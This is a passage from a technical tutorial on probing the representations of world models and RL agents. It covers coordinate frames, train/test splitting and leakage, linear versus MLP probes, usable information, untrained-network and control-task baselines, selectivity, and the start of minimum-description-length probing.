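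If a probe tests whether an agent remembers an object, the recordings must show when the object was last in view. Otherwise, a good average score may come entirely from steps at which the agent can see the object. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) tests memory of moving blocks. Its models receive 70 frames and predict the next 70, and a probe must decode the position of a block of a particular colour even when it is out of view. Because the blocks keep moving, a good score requires predicting a block's movement as well as remembering its last visible position.

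No probe can recover a fact that the network's inputs do not contain. In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) probed released versions of LeWorldModel, which encodes each frame separately. Linear probes recovered position with an R² of 0.94 to 0.98, but their R² for velocity was about zero. A single sharp frame does not show how fast anything is moving, so a better encoder would not have helped. Linear probes on three consecutive frames also failed, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recovered velocity from three frames using MLP probes on versions of the model they trained themselves. In the cart simulation, their velocity error was about 10% of the error of a control with shuffled labels when the model received three frames, and 130% when it received one. The two studies used different environments and probes, so the failure with three frames may not be general.

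Most recordings already include rewards and actions, so labels for reward and expert action take little extra work to obtain. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, took both from the logs of a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned Atari games by estimating future reward. They trained their encoders on frames from early in the DQN's training, when it was still weak, and their probes on its last 100,000 frames, treating its late actions as the expert's. The reward probe predicted only whether a reward had occurred. Even if a probe predicts the expert's action accurately, the agent under study would not necessarily choose that action.

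A label taken from behaviour also reflects the demonstrator's detours. *FlexiWorld* (2026) trains a probe to predict the number of recorded steps between the current image and a goal image, and notes that this is not the minimum time to the goal. If the demonstrator took 40 steps where 15 would do, a prediction of 15 would be marked wrong.

### The coordinate frame

Suppose an object is at position p on a map, and the agent is at position q with heading θ, measured anticlockwise from the map's x-axis. The object's position relative to the agent is

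e = R(−θ)(p − q),

where R(θ) is a rotation by the angle θ. If the agent is at (2, 3) facing north and the object is at (3, 5), then p − q is (1, 2) and e is (2, −1), which means two tiles ahead and one to the right.

An agent placed in an unknown maze can learn e from what it sees, but not p or q. If we shifted the whole maze ten tiles to the east, p and q would change while every image, and so every activation, stayed the same. No probe could recover p from the representation alone, however good the agent's memory. A researcher can solve this in three ways:

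- Use agent-centred coordinates, so that the probe predicts e.
- Measure positions from the agent's starting point. The axes should then follow the agent's starting heading, unless something in the scene shows which way is north.
- Give the probe the agent's true pose, as the Memory Maze does. The probe then has to compute p = q + R(θ)e, which multiplies the stored e by the sine and cosine of the heading, so a linear probe is not enough.

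Global coordinates are a reasonable target if the agent always trained in the same place. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) trained an agent to find its way through parts of London and New York, with a separate recurrent network for each region, so the agent's weights could encode a fixed map. The paper decoded the agent's position and its goal as squares on the city map. It also decoded the direction to the goal relative to the agent, but the average error was about 60°, compared with 90° for random guesses, so the evidence that the agent represented this direction was weak at best.

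Decoding the same information in two frames of reference can show which form is easier to extract. *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent* (2018) decoded a goal's location both as one of 15 × 15 squares on the map and as one of 16 angles and 22 distances from the agent. The raw accuracies of these two probes are not directly comparable, since the first has 225 possible answers and the second has 352.

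Angles wrap around at 360° in any reference frame, so squared error can overstate a probe's mistake. If the true heading is 359° and the probe predicts 1°, the prediction is off by 2°, but the squared error uses a difference of 358°. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider avoid this by using the sine and cosine of the pendulum and pole angles as labels.

### Splitting the recordings

Consecutive frames are nearly identical. If a researcher shuffles all the frames and keeps 20% for testing, 96% of test frames (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) will have at least one neighbour in the training set, with almost the same activations and the same label. A probe can then score well by recalling the neighbour. When Zhang and colleagues split their data this way in an early version of the velocity test, they got an R² of about 0.86 for information that was not there. The high score disappeared when they kept each episode entirely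 in either the training set or the test set.

Leakage does not always raise scores by much. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) probes language models for the probable hidden state of the process that generated their input. The median R² was 0.986 with a random split and 0.976 when the test data came from a different sequence. Leakage has less room to raise a score when the probe would do well without it. The researchers knew the effect was small only because they tested both splits.

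A random split can still support a narrower claim. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) splits 20,000 sampled frames at random for its position probe. It states that the result shows that position is decodable but does not measure generalisation to new episodes.

Training on the start of each episode and testing on its end does not prevent leakage when the decoded facts stay the same throughout. In a maze, for example, the same walls would appear in both halves. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) measured this for a different problem, separating the colour of surfaces in a film from the light that falls on them. Quality was 17.65 decibels with a random split, 17.28 with a split by time and 16.16 with entirely new scenes, so splitting by time removed only about a quarter of the inflation in the random-split score.

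The right unit for splitting the data into training and test sets depends on the claim. Every episode of the Memory Maze has a new maze, so a split by episode is also a split by layout. If an environment reused ten floor plans for thousands of episodes, a probe could identify the plan from one distinctive doorway and predict the rest from its training data. A claim about new layouts would then need test episodes from floor plans that were not in the probe's training data. *NavVerse* (2026), a navigation benchmark, separates its training and test scenes for this reason. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) tests its probes on new demonstrations of familiar tasks and also on new tasks, and treats the new tasks as a separate, stricter test.

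FlexiWorld holds out test episodes when training its probes, but not when training the world model. The probe scores therefore do not show how well the world model represents episodes that are new to it.

The number of frames also overstates the amount of evidence. The Memory Maze training set has 29 million frames but only 29,000 independent floor plans, because each maze is recorded for 1,000 steps. On the 9×9 grid, these plans provide about 2.3 million wall labels, many of which are the same in nearly every maze. The benchmark's probe has more than 5 million weights, so it could in principle memorise every plan in the training set.

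The same is true of the test set, where 1,000 mazes with 500 scored steps each give half a million frames. If a probe's accuracy varies from maze to maze with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the average is 5/√1,000, or about 0.16 points. Someone who treated every frame as independent and used the same standard deviation would get 0.007 points, and might mistake a 0.05-point difference between two models for a real one.

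## Choosing where to read and how strong a probe to use

After preparing the recordings and labels, a researcher has to choose which activations to feed the probe and whether the probe should be linear or an MLP. A poor choice of either can make it look as if a network has lost information that it still stores.

### The read-out site

In Deng and colleagues' tests on the 9×9 Memory Maze, the probe got 88.4% of the wall tiles right for S4WM and 98.3% for S5WM, or about 72 and 80 of the 81 tiles. The two world models have nearly the same design, but the researchers probed them in different places.

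In these tests, Deng and colleagues gave every probe a vector that encodes the current image, along with either RSSM's recurrent state or the output of S4WM's final block. Nearly everything that RSSM remembers has to pass through its recurrent state. In S4WM, each layer has its own hidden state that carries information from step to step, and the model uses the final block's output to predict the current image. Information about a wall three rooms back doesn't help predict that image, so it can stay in the hidden states and be absent from the output. For this reason, Deng and colleagues conjecture that S4WM's output holds mostly local information, while its hidden states hold the global information.

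The researchers could not easily test this on S4WM because its hidden state is typically 64 times larger than the block output, too large to be a practical probe input. They therefore replaced the S4 layers with S5 layers, which have a much smaller hidden state, and gave the probe a hidden state from every block.

This changed the architecture, the read-out site and the number of blocks read together. S5WM may also simply remember more. After the tour of four rooms, its squared error in predicting the next 500 images was 19.2, compared with 44.0 for S4WM. But S4WM predicted those images far better than RSSM did and still got a lower probe score, as one would expect if the probe was reading S4WM in the wrong place. Probing S5WM at its block outputs would help show how much the read-out site matters. If its score fell to around 88%, the site would explain most of the difference.

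TSSM-XL, the Transformer model, keeps its memory in a cache of activations from earlier steps, so a probe that reads only the latest output can miss a floor plan that is still in the cache.

### Layers, patches and pooling

A researcher can also train a separate probe on each layer, as Alain and Bengio did. If the network has twelve layers, the best test score is partly luck, so the researcher should choose the layer using separate validation episodes. If the question is what information a policy could use, the natural place to probe is the vector that the policy receives.

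With an image encoder, researchers must also choose between probing the vectors for parts of an image and probing a single vector for the whole image. The encoder in *LeWorldModel* is a vision transformer, which divides each image of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 square patches and computes a vector for each. It also computes a summary vector for the whole image, which a final projection turns into the 192 numbers that the world model uses and the probes read. DINO-WM, another world model in the same tests, keeps the patch vectors from its image encoder, DINOv2.

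To probe patch vectors, a researcher has to combine them. Averaging them can destroy information about position. Suppose each patch had a single number, 1 if it contained the ball and 0 otherwise. The average would be 1/256 wherever the ball was. In practice, patch vectors also carry some information about their own location, so averaging loses less. Joining the vectors end to end keeps everything, but 256 vectors of 192 numbers make 49,152 inputs. A linear probe for two coordinates would then have 98,306 parameters, compared with 386 for a single vector, and would need far more data to avoid overfitting.

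The choice of probe matters a great deal for DINO-WM. In the two-room arena, a linear probe for the agent's position reached a Pearson r of 0.824 on DINO-WM, while an MLP probe reached 0.999. A linear probe on LeWorldModel reached 0.996. The position was almost perfectly recoverable from DINO-WM, although the linear scores alone would suggest that the model encoded it poorly. The way the researchers combined the patch vectors may partly explain DINO-WM's low linear score.

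### Why a linear probe can miss a stored fact

Suppose a network stores a heading θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), which avoids the jump where the angle wraps around. The angle θ is not a weighted sum of its cosine and sine. If the headings are spread evenly between −180° and 180°, the best linear probe predicts 2 sin θ, in radians. It predicts 1 radian, or 57°, for true headings of both 30° and 150°, because their sines are equal. The probe's R² is 0.61 and its r is 0.78, even though the network stores the heading exactly.

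The researcher can fix this by making the probe predict the sine and cosine instead of the angle. But if the network stored θ itself, this change would make the probe do worse, because a linear probe that reads θ cannot predict cos θ at all over this range. A linear probe tests whether the network stores a fact in a form that a weighted sum can turn into the label.

An object's position relative to the agent is harder still. Suppose the network stores the object's offset from the agent in map coordinates, x tiles east and y tiles north, along with the cosine and sine of the agent's heading, measured anticlockwise from east. The object's distance ahead of the agent is

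ahead = x cos θ + y sin θ.

Each term is a product of two stored numbers. Four cases with y = 0 are enough to defeat every linear probe:

| Object's offset x | Agent faces | cos θ | Tiles ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | east | 1 | 3 |
| −3 | west | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | west | −1 | −3 |
| −3 | east | 1 | −3 |

A linear probe outputs w·x + v·cos θ + b (sin θ is 0 in all four cases). If we add its outputs for the top two rows, the terms in x and cos θ cancel and leave 2b, which has to equal 6, so b must be 3. The bottom two rows also add up to 2b, but their sum has to equal −6, so b must be −3. No linear probe can satisfy both. The best one outputs 0 for every row and is wrong by three tiles each time.

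An MLP probe needs only two hidden units to give the right answer in all four rows. It can compute 3(|x/3 + cos θ| − 1), using the two units together to produce the absolute value. The Memory Maze's four-layer probe has to do a similar calculation.

The MLP probe's success here has two possible explanations. The network may store the object's position relative to the agent, or it may store an offset and a heading that the probe then combines.

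### The block's angle in Push-T

Push-T is a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. Three papers from 2026 trained probes to predict the block's angle from a world model's representation of a single frame. *Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) changed the training term that keeps LeWorldModel's representations spread out, applying it separately to many small projections of the representation. *Fast LeWorldModel* changed the prediction task so that the model predicts the results of action sequences of several lengths at once. PLDM is an earlier world model trained from pixels.

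| Model | Linear r | Linear MSE | MLP r | MLP MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 0.745 | 0.446 | 0.972 | 0.056 |
| Fast LeWorldModel | 0.828 | 0.314 | 0.995 | 0.009 |
| Sub-JEPA | 0.884 | 0.218 | 0.990 | 0.021 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.902 | 0.187 | 0.990 | 0.021 |
| DINO-WM | 0.979 | 0.050 | 0.995 | 0.009 |

For LeWorldModel's MLP probe, Zhao and colleagues give an r of 0.989 rather than 0.990, a negligible difference. The improvement over the linear probe, which has an r of 0.902, is much larger when measured by MSE. The MSE is close to 1 − r² in nearly every case, which suggests that the researchers scaled the angles to a variance of 1. If so, the MSE is the share of the variance that the probe fails to explain. For LeWorldModel, it falls from 19% with the linear probe to 2% with the MLP probe, so a linear probe misses a substantial part of the information about the angle in the representation.

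The choice of probe also reverses a ranking. LeWorldModel scores better than Fast LeWorldModel on the angle with a linear probe but worse with an MLP probe. Together, the scores suggest that Fast LeWorldModel stores the angle more precisely but less linearly. Someone who ran only one probe could conclude simply that the new prediction task had damaged the model's record of the angle, or that it had improved it. *Fast LeWorldModel* attributes the extra precision to this task, because a model has to keep fine physical detail to predict the results of longer action sequences.

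Zhao and colleagues suggest that their model scores lower on linear probes because rotation is inherently nonlinear, and that dividing the representation into separate projections may break up its structure. They did not test this. A simple check would be to repeat the linear probes with the sine and cosine of the angle as targets and see how much of the gap remains.

A high Pearson r can also hide large errors, because r ignores errors of scale and offset. In *LeWorldModel*, DINO-WM had the highest linear-probe r of any model for the agent's location in Push-T, 0.977, but its MSE was 1.888. If the location also has a variance of 1, a probe that always predicted the average would have had a lower MSE, of 1.

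Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) used a read-out weaker than a linear probe in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*. They trained LeWorldModel on a scene with one ball that the agent controls and another that bounces on its own. For pairs of frames, they compared the distance between the two representations with the distance each ball had moved. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the bouncing ball and about 0 for the controlled one, and they concluded that the encoder had failed to preserve the controlled ball's position.

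The conclusion may be right, but distances cannot establish it. A distance weights all the numbers in the representation equally, so a fact stored in a few small numbers barely affects it. A linear probe can give those numbers large weights. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.02 for LeWorldModel. *LeWorldModel* reports that a linear probe recovered the cube's position in the same task with an r of 0.997. The models came from separate training runs, but the contrast is large enough to show that a low correlation is poor evidence of missing information.

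### The case for the strongest probe

Language researchers have argued at length over how strong a probe should be. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the best-performing probe available, however complex. They start from the view that probing should estimate the mutual information between the representation Z and the fact Y,

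I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

H(Y) is the entropy of the fact, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. A probe's average cross-entropy equals H(Y | Z) plus a nonnegative penalty for the difference between its predictions and the true probabilities. Subtracting this cross-entropy from H(Y) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound.

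Pimentel and colleagues see a false dichotomy in the usual objection to strong probes, which is that a probe may have learned the task instead of revealing what the representation encodes. A probe that sees only Z can predict Y only if Z contains information about Y, so on their view learning the task and finding the information are the same thing.

Their argument has an awkward consequence. By the data processing inequality, no calculation can add information about the world to its input. An agent computes its representation from its history, so

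I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; history).

If the encoder is invertible, meaning that it gives every history a different representation, one could in principle reconstruct the history from Z, so Z contains as much information about the probed property as the history does. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT, a language model, is invertible because two different sentences are extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same vectors. BERT's vectors would then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Likewise, a trained encoder, an untrained one and the raw recording would all contain the same amount of information about the property if none of them merged two histories. Mutual information therefore cannot rank invertible encoders, and Pimentel and colleagues question whether probing makes sense without a formal definition of ease of extraction.

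### Usable information

In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) point out that mutual information measures what someone could extract if they already knew the true probabilities, whereas a probe has to learn them from limited examples. They instead measure how much information a learner can extract after seeing a given amount of data, and plot the result as a learning curve. By this measure, processing data can increase the information a learner gets from it, and a representation can even be harmful. With very little data, learners given BERT's high-dimensional vectors overfitted and predicted worse than a simple model that ignored the vectors.

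A related measure limits the kind of probe instead of the amount of data. It is usable information, which Pimentel and Cotterell credit to a 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues:

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

V is the permitted family of probes, such as all linear probes. H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any probe in V can reach when predicting Y from Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without Z. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

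Suppose the four cases in the table above are equally likely and the probe only has to predict whether the object is ahead of the agent or behind it, which is 1 bit of information. No linear classifier can do better than assigning a probability of 50% to each answer, so the linear usable information is 0. An MLP can get every case right, so the usable information for MLPs is 1 bit. If the network adds a unit that holds the product of x and cos θ, the mutual information stays at 1 bit because the new unit can be computed from the old ones, but the linear usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. Later layers of a network can make information easier to decode in this way without increasing the mutual information.

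The familiar scores already measure usable information. Suppose each probe in V outputs a normal distribution with a fixed variance σ². The constant terms in the two cross-entropies cancel, and what remains is

I_V(Z→Y) = (Var(Y) − MSE) / (2σ²) = R² × Var(Y) / (2σ²),

where the MSE and R² are those of the best probe in the family. The R² of a linear probe therefore estimates linear usable information, up to a constant factor, and the R² of an MLP probe does the same for MLPs.

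This makes usable information practical, but the answer depends on V, so the researcher has to justify the choice of V. A linear family suits a network whose later parts read the representation through a weighted sum. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that linear probes work so well on language models because these models pass information between layers largely through linear maps. They also trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. In one kind of solution, the MLP got about 95% of the answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In training runs where the network arranged the numbers in a circle, the linear probe succeeded too.

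The linear probe missed most of the information this network used to produce its answers. Many agents also have a nonlinear policy on top of their representation, so the policy may be able to extract a fact even when a linear probe scores low. In that case, an MLP about the size of the policy is a reasonable choice for V, though it shows only what the policy could extract, not what it does extract.

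### Why forgetting is different

The tie between encoders depends on invertibility, and an agent's memory is usually not invertible. Suppose the agent in the toy corridor remembers only its last three observations. It has walked from cell 1 to cell 7, and the key was equally likely to be in cell 2, 3 or 4. The full history shows which cell held the key, so it carries log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, about the key's location. The memory contains three observations of empty cells in every case, so it carries 0 bits about the location, and no probe can recover it, however strong. Likewise, a recurrent network that has lost a fact cannot recover it without observing new evidence.

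In theory, a single number with unlimited digits could store an entire history, but real activations have limited precision, a constraint Pimentel and colleagues explicitly set aside. A state of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each can hold at most 32,768 bits, while the uncompressed images from 1,000 steps in the Memory Maze take about 98 million bits. The network has to drop most of this, but it has ample room for a 9×9 floor plan, which takes at most 81 bits. Whether the floor plan survives depends mainly on what the network learned to keep during training.

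Deng and colleagues varied the size of a memory directly. They gave TSSM-XL caches of different lengths and repeated the four-room test, in which the tour lasts about 500 steps:

| Cache length | Squared error of predicted images |
|---|---|
| 128 | 224.4 |
| 256 | 124.4 |
| 512 | 38.4 |

The error fell sharply once the cache was long enough to cover the whole tour. This test measures predictions rather than probe scores, but the result is consistent with the shorter caches having lost information about the rooms.

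The total amount of information stored in a memory distinguishes good models from bad ones, so a strong probe is much easier to justify for a memory than for an encoder of single images. If a strong probe recovers the floor plan, the network has retained it, whereas a low score from a linear probe doesn't show whether the floor plan has been lost.

### Report both probes

The practical rule is to train a linear probe and an MLP probe on the same activations, report both scores, and say what the gap between them means.

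| Linear probe | MLP probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The network stores the fact in a form that is easy to extract |
| Low | High | The network stores the fact in a nonlinear form, or stores other facts from which the MLP works it out |
| Low | Low | The fact is missing, the researcher read the wrong site, or both probes are too weak |
| High | Low | The MLP overfitted or trained badly, since it should be able to match a linear probe |

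If a linear probe scores low and an MLP probe scores high, that is a reason to train another linear probe with the label in a different form, such as a sine and cosine instead of an angle, or a map offset instead of a position relative to the agent. If the new probe scores well, the gap came from the form of the label. If it does not, the MLP may be computing much of the label itself rather than reading it from the representation, and control tasks can help measure how much.

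When both probes score low, another model's scores can help show whether the encoder dropped the information or the images lacked it. In the cube task, probes for the rotation of the robot's gripper reached an r of only 0.124 (linear) and 0.213 (MLP) on LeWorldModel, but 0.828 and 0.917 on DINO-WM. The images therefore contained the rotation, and LeWorldModel's encoder had probably dropped most of it. For the rotation of the cube itself, no model's r exceeded 0.411 with either probe. A plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so the images may not have contained its rotation.

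## Baselines and controls that separate the model from the probe

A high probe score does not by itself show that a network learned to represent a fact during training. The fact may nearly always have the same value, or it may be directly visible in the agent's observation. A network with random weights might preserve it just as well, or the probe may have learned to compute it from other information. To test these explanations, researchers train the same probe on a different input or different labels and compare the scores.

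### Base rates and clocks

The simplest baseline is a constant predictor, which always predicts the most common category or the average value. R² already includes this comparison, because always predicting the average scores 0. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, linear probes predict a value that stays at 0 throughout a failed robot trial and rises towards 1 as a successful trial nears its end. On the RobotWin benchmark, a probe on the robot policy Pi0.5 reached an R² of 0.87 for new demonstrations of familiar tasks. For new tasks the R² was −0.85, which is worse than always predicting the average.

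In a similar test, the shuffled-label control, the researcher permutes the training labels, trains the probe as usual and scores it on held-out data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that this checks whether the score depends on the match between activations and labels, or only on the balance of labels and the fitting procedure. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained their shuffled controls on the true simulator state instead of on any model's activations. This gave all their world models the same baseline, but it could not show how much a probe might learn from a particular representation.

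A constant baseline is often too easy to beat, because many facts change predictably during an episode. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) probes video-language models for whether they have seen enough of a video to answer a question, and requires the probe to beat a "stopwatch" baseline that uses only the elapsed time. It also trains a probe on only brightness, contrast and motion. That probe's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, was between 0.58 and 0.66. Guessing gives 0.5, but a score of 0.6 from a probe on the model would still be very weak evidence that the model represents whether it has seen enough.

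### What the current observation gives away

A researcher can test whether a network remembers a fact by training the same probe on the current observation alone and comparing the results. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent that plays Sokoban, where the observation is a small grid of symbols. This baseline can be too weak for camera images, because a linear probe on raw pixels may fail to locate an object in plain view. A researcher could then mistake the network's visual processing for memory.

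A probe on a memoryless encoder, like the no-memory baseline of the Memory Maze, avoids this problem. If the agent's representation scores higher, the difference is evidence of memory, provided the encoder extracts about as much information from each observation as the agent does.

The same comparison shows how much a robot policy's training added to general-purpose vision. These are the R² values from *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* for new tasks on its main benchmark, LIBERO-Goal:

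| Input to the probe | R² |
|---|---|
| Pi0.5 (robot policy) | 0.551 |
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.549 |
| DINOv2 (general image encoder) | 0.510 |
| CLIP (general image encoder) | 0.510 |
| Random projection | 0.392 |
| Robot's own joint and gripper state | 0.111 |
| Pi0 (robot policy) | 0.070 |
| Share of the trial elapsed | 0.030 |
| Task identity | −0.002 |

Elapsed time and task identity barely predict success, so they cannot account for the policies' scores. But two image encoders that were never trained to control a robot score within about 0.04 of the best policy. The policies carry information about success, though a good image encoder would extract most of it anyway.

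The random projection is harder to interpret. The paper treats its result of 0.39 as the part of the target that can be predicted from the geometry of the dataset. That is correct if the projection is applied to raw images. But a random projection of a trained network's activations keeps part of what the network learned, so *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* treats it as a test of compression, not as a chance baseline.

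*Why2Speak* (2026) studies policies that reason in text before deciding whether to act. Baselines that used only the input text explained much of the probes' apparent ability to find the decision in the activations before the reasoning began. Differences between the sets of examples further inflated this apparent signal.

### What an untrained network preserves

To test what the architecture contributes, the researcher trains the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, as Pasukonis and colleagues did, using the same recordings and read-out site. Equal scores on the trained and untrained networks would mean the information is stored, but training did not put it there or make it easier to extract.

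Linear probes can score well on untrained networks, as the Atari results showed. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain why. A wide random network computes many different nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough of them can approximate almost any smooth target. In a simulation, they passed a pair of numbers through 256 random cosine functions and fed the results to a small network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the pair almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained.

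They also ran the prediction in reverse, from the facts to the activations:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖z − (Wy + b)‖² / E‖z − E[z]‖².

Here y is the vector of facts, and W and b are fitted to predict the activations z. The reverse score is the share of the activations' variance that this linear function explains. At a width of 1,024, it was 0.99 for a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), 0.78 for one trained without it, and about 0.2 for the untrained network. An agent that stores many facts will have a low reverse score for each one, so Kutluozen and colleagues also divide the score by the highest value that the same number of facts could reach. Even then, a low score does not show that the agent ignores a fact, because a direction in the activations with little variance can still affect its actions.

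*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) shows why the untrained baseline matters. It probes a network that learned arithmetic on whole numbers. Probes recovered some remainders perfectly from the trained network, but also from an untrained one and from the raw digits, so training had not made those remainders any more recoverable. Probes did better on the trained network than on these baselines only when the target combined several digits.

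*Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2026) probes for a recorded action with 38 components. The probe got 76.6% of the components right from an untrained network and 90.0% from a pre-trained one. It got all 38 right in 0.10% of cases with the untrained network and 4.52% with the pre-trained one. This 45-fold gap is better evidence that pre-training helped than the comparison the paper uses. The paper notes that independent errors would give the pre-trained network a rate of only 0.90³⁸, or about 1.8%, and concludes that pre-training captured how the components fit together. But the untrained network's rate was also higher than independent errors would give, by a factor of 25 (0.10% against 0.766³⁸, or 0.004%). Some states are probably easier than others, which makes errors cluster in any network.

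*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* reports a reproduction of LeWorldModel in which a position probe scored well after a single epoch and in every configuration, including those where the part of the model that predicts the future never converged. A good probe score may therefore reveal little about training. Probing an untrained encoder on the same frames would show how much of the score depends on training.

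### A supervised upper bound

Low probe scores also need a control, such as a network trained directly on the probe's labels, which the Memory Maze uses as its supervised baseline. If this network also scores low, the observations may lack the information, or the architecture may be unable to keep it. If it scores high, the information was available, but the original training did not preserve it in a form the probe could read.

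### Control tasks and selectivity

The baselines so far change the probe's input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, keep the input and change the labels, to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about grammar helps to predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

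selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so its extra capacity went almost entirely into memorising. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and the right amount of weight decay helped, but dropout, the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not.

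A linear probe for parts of speech had a selectivity of 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. Accuracy alone, at 96.6% for ELMo and 96.3% for the untrained network, would suggest that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

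### Random labels for grid cells

For an agent, the cell it stands in can play the part of the word. Suppose an agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid, divided into four square rooms of 25 cells, and the probe has to predict which room it is in. For the control task, the researcher paints each cell in one of four colours at random, using each colour 25 times, and keeps the colours the same in every episode. The agent never sees them. The probe then has to predict the colour of the agent's cell. The following numbers are invented:

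| Probe | Room (%) | Random colour (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96 | 41 | 55 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 99 | 97 | 2 |

The MLP can evidently identify the cell and look up its label. Its 99% shows that the network stores the agent's location, but not that it groups cells into rooms. The linear probe cannot memorise the colours nearly as well, so its 96% depends on the rooms being arranged simply in the representation. This arrangement could still come from the network storing two plain coordinates, from which a linear classifier can tell the four rooms apart.

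The test episodes have to revisit cells from the training episodes. If they visited only new cells, no probe could predict their colours, and every probe would look selective. Every test maze in the Memory Maze is new, so giving each maze its own random label would not work either.

Shuffling labels frame by frame cannot replace a control task. The shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to the test data, so even a probe with a huge capacity to memorise scores at chance there.

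Recordings are also ordered in time, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls that account for order in a sequence model. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a chain of reasoning will lead to success when inserted into another run. Earlier states lead to success more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, to measure how well the probe recovers position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other link between states and labels. For an agent, the time step would replace the position.

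*Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a task with nested brackets, the real probes scored 1.00, while the control probes scored about 0.24, the score achievable from position alone. A researcher could apply this control to an agent by pairing the activations from one episode with the labels from another. If the control still scored well, that would mean the labels follow a similar schedule in every episode.

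### The objection to selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues, who favour the strongest available probe, object that selectivity penalises a probe for performing well. The best strategy on a control task is a lookup table that returns the label each word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. Maximising selectivity therefore means choosing a probe that is bad at memorising, although memorising is part of knowing a language. It is arguably also part of an agent's knowledge of a building.

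*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity conflicted with other evidence. Its probe uses a learned prompt to make a language model produce the labels. The probe got 74% of the random tags right, about 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe in the paper, but the other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels is due to the probe alone. A representation that makes words easy to identify also makes their random tags easier to learn.

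The objection is right about claims that information is stored, which do not depend on how much the probe itself learns. Claims that the information is easy to extract do depend on this, and a control task helps to measure it. Hewitt and Liang also weigh selectivity against accuracy. They accept that one might choose an MLP probe for a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, where MLPs remained the most accurate even after tuning for selectivity. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) recommends measuring a probe against a randomised control instead of by raw cross-entropy, even when the aim is to estimate mutual information.

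The first question about an agent's memory is usually whether it retained a fact at all, so a strong probe with an untrained network as a control is the better starting point. Selectivity can then help show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own ability to learn the task.

### Charging the probe for its data

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, allow a probe of any strength but penalize it for how much it has to learn. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations predict the labels in a simple way, a few examples are enough to learn the rule, and the remaining labels take almost no bits to send.

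The version that is easier to implement, the online code, works as follows:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, training procedure and random seed, and divide the data into blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S.
2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
3. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
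5. They repeat steps 3 and 4, training a new probe on all the labels sent so far, until Bob has everything.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(y_{t_i+1}, …, y_{t_{i+1}} | z_{t_i+1}, …, z_{t_{i+1}}),

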